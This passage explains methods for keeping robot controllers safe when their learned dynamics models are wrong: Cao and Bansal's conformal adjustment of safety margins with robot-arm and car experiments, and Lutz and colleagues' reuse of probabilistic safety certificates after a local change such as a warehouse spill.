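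At each step, the method measures the distance between the predicted description and the one computed from the actual image. It uses these distances to set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, then takes the lowest safety value in that ball. If the actual description falls outside the ball, an adaptive conformal update increases the radius, up to a cap set from calibration runs.

The theorem limits how often the error exceeds the radius if the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. With the settings used for a simulated arm, it allows the error to exceed the radius at up to 47 of the first 100 steps, and this limit holds only with 95 percent probability. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the backup policy's actions can break exchangeability and that the method gives no formal safety guarantee.

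In the gain-error example, each residual is 2 percent larger than the last, so a radius based on past errors would always be slightly too small. The update would raise the radius to its cap after about six misses. The protection would then depend on whether the calibration runs contained errors as large as future errors.

The experiments support the method as a practical aid. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area that made it 1.5 times as fast as the model predicted. With an earlier method, which checks for disagreement among several models, the car crashed because the models all made the same wrong prediction. With the newer method, the measured error rose at once, and the corrected safety value triggered the backup policy in time.

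Cao and Bansal compared four methods on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying recorded successes and failures in 480 runs. When the model received delayed images, their method prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative. In simulations with a wrong model, the method based on disagreement had the fewest failures, but it often stalled before finishing the task.

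### Reusing part of a certificate

If the dynamics have changed only in a known region, the rest of the proof may still be useful. Lutz and colleagues assume nothing about the behavior inside that region and treat entering it as a failure. Outside the region, the dynamics and the noise distribution must be exactly as before.

Their certificate C is at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in unsafe states, where ρ is the certified probability of reaching a target safely. If c is the smallest value of C in the changed region and is at least 1, the new guarantee is

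min(ρ, 1 − 1/c).

The machine can enter the region only if C rises to at least c, which happens with probability at most 1/c. The formula gives the best guarantee that the old certificate can support without more information about the change.

The same argument works for the barrier functions in the earlier sections. In the first numerical case, B(x) = x² and the certificate is 95 percent over 100 steps. If the model is right up to |x| = 0.5 and unreliable beyond it, B is at least 0.25 throughout the unreliable region. The probability of reaching that region is at most 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, so the engineer keeps an 80 percent certificate. If the model is unreliable beyond 0.3, the certificate drops to 44 percent. The method can't help with the gain-error plant, whose model is wrong everywhere except at zero.

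In the warehouse example, a spill makes one room unpredictable. The guarantee for a trip between two other rooms falls from 0.88 to 0.70. The guarantee for a longer trip whose planned route crosses the spill falls to zero. Another route for that trip, through already certified rooms, still has a guarantee of at least 0.33.

Lutz and colleagues repeated the longer trip with the change in each of seven rooms. Reusing the old certificates gave an average guarantee of 0.38, refining them by further training gave 0.42, and training new ones from scratch gave only 0.20. For single trips, training from scratch took about 15 minutes on average, roughly a thousand times as long as reusing the old certificate.

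A drift alarm indicates that the condition failed somewhere along the path, but this method requires knowing where the failure begins and ends. The engineer has to locate the change by other means, such as a camera that shows the spill.
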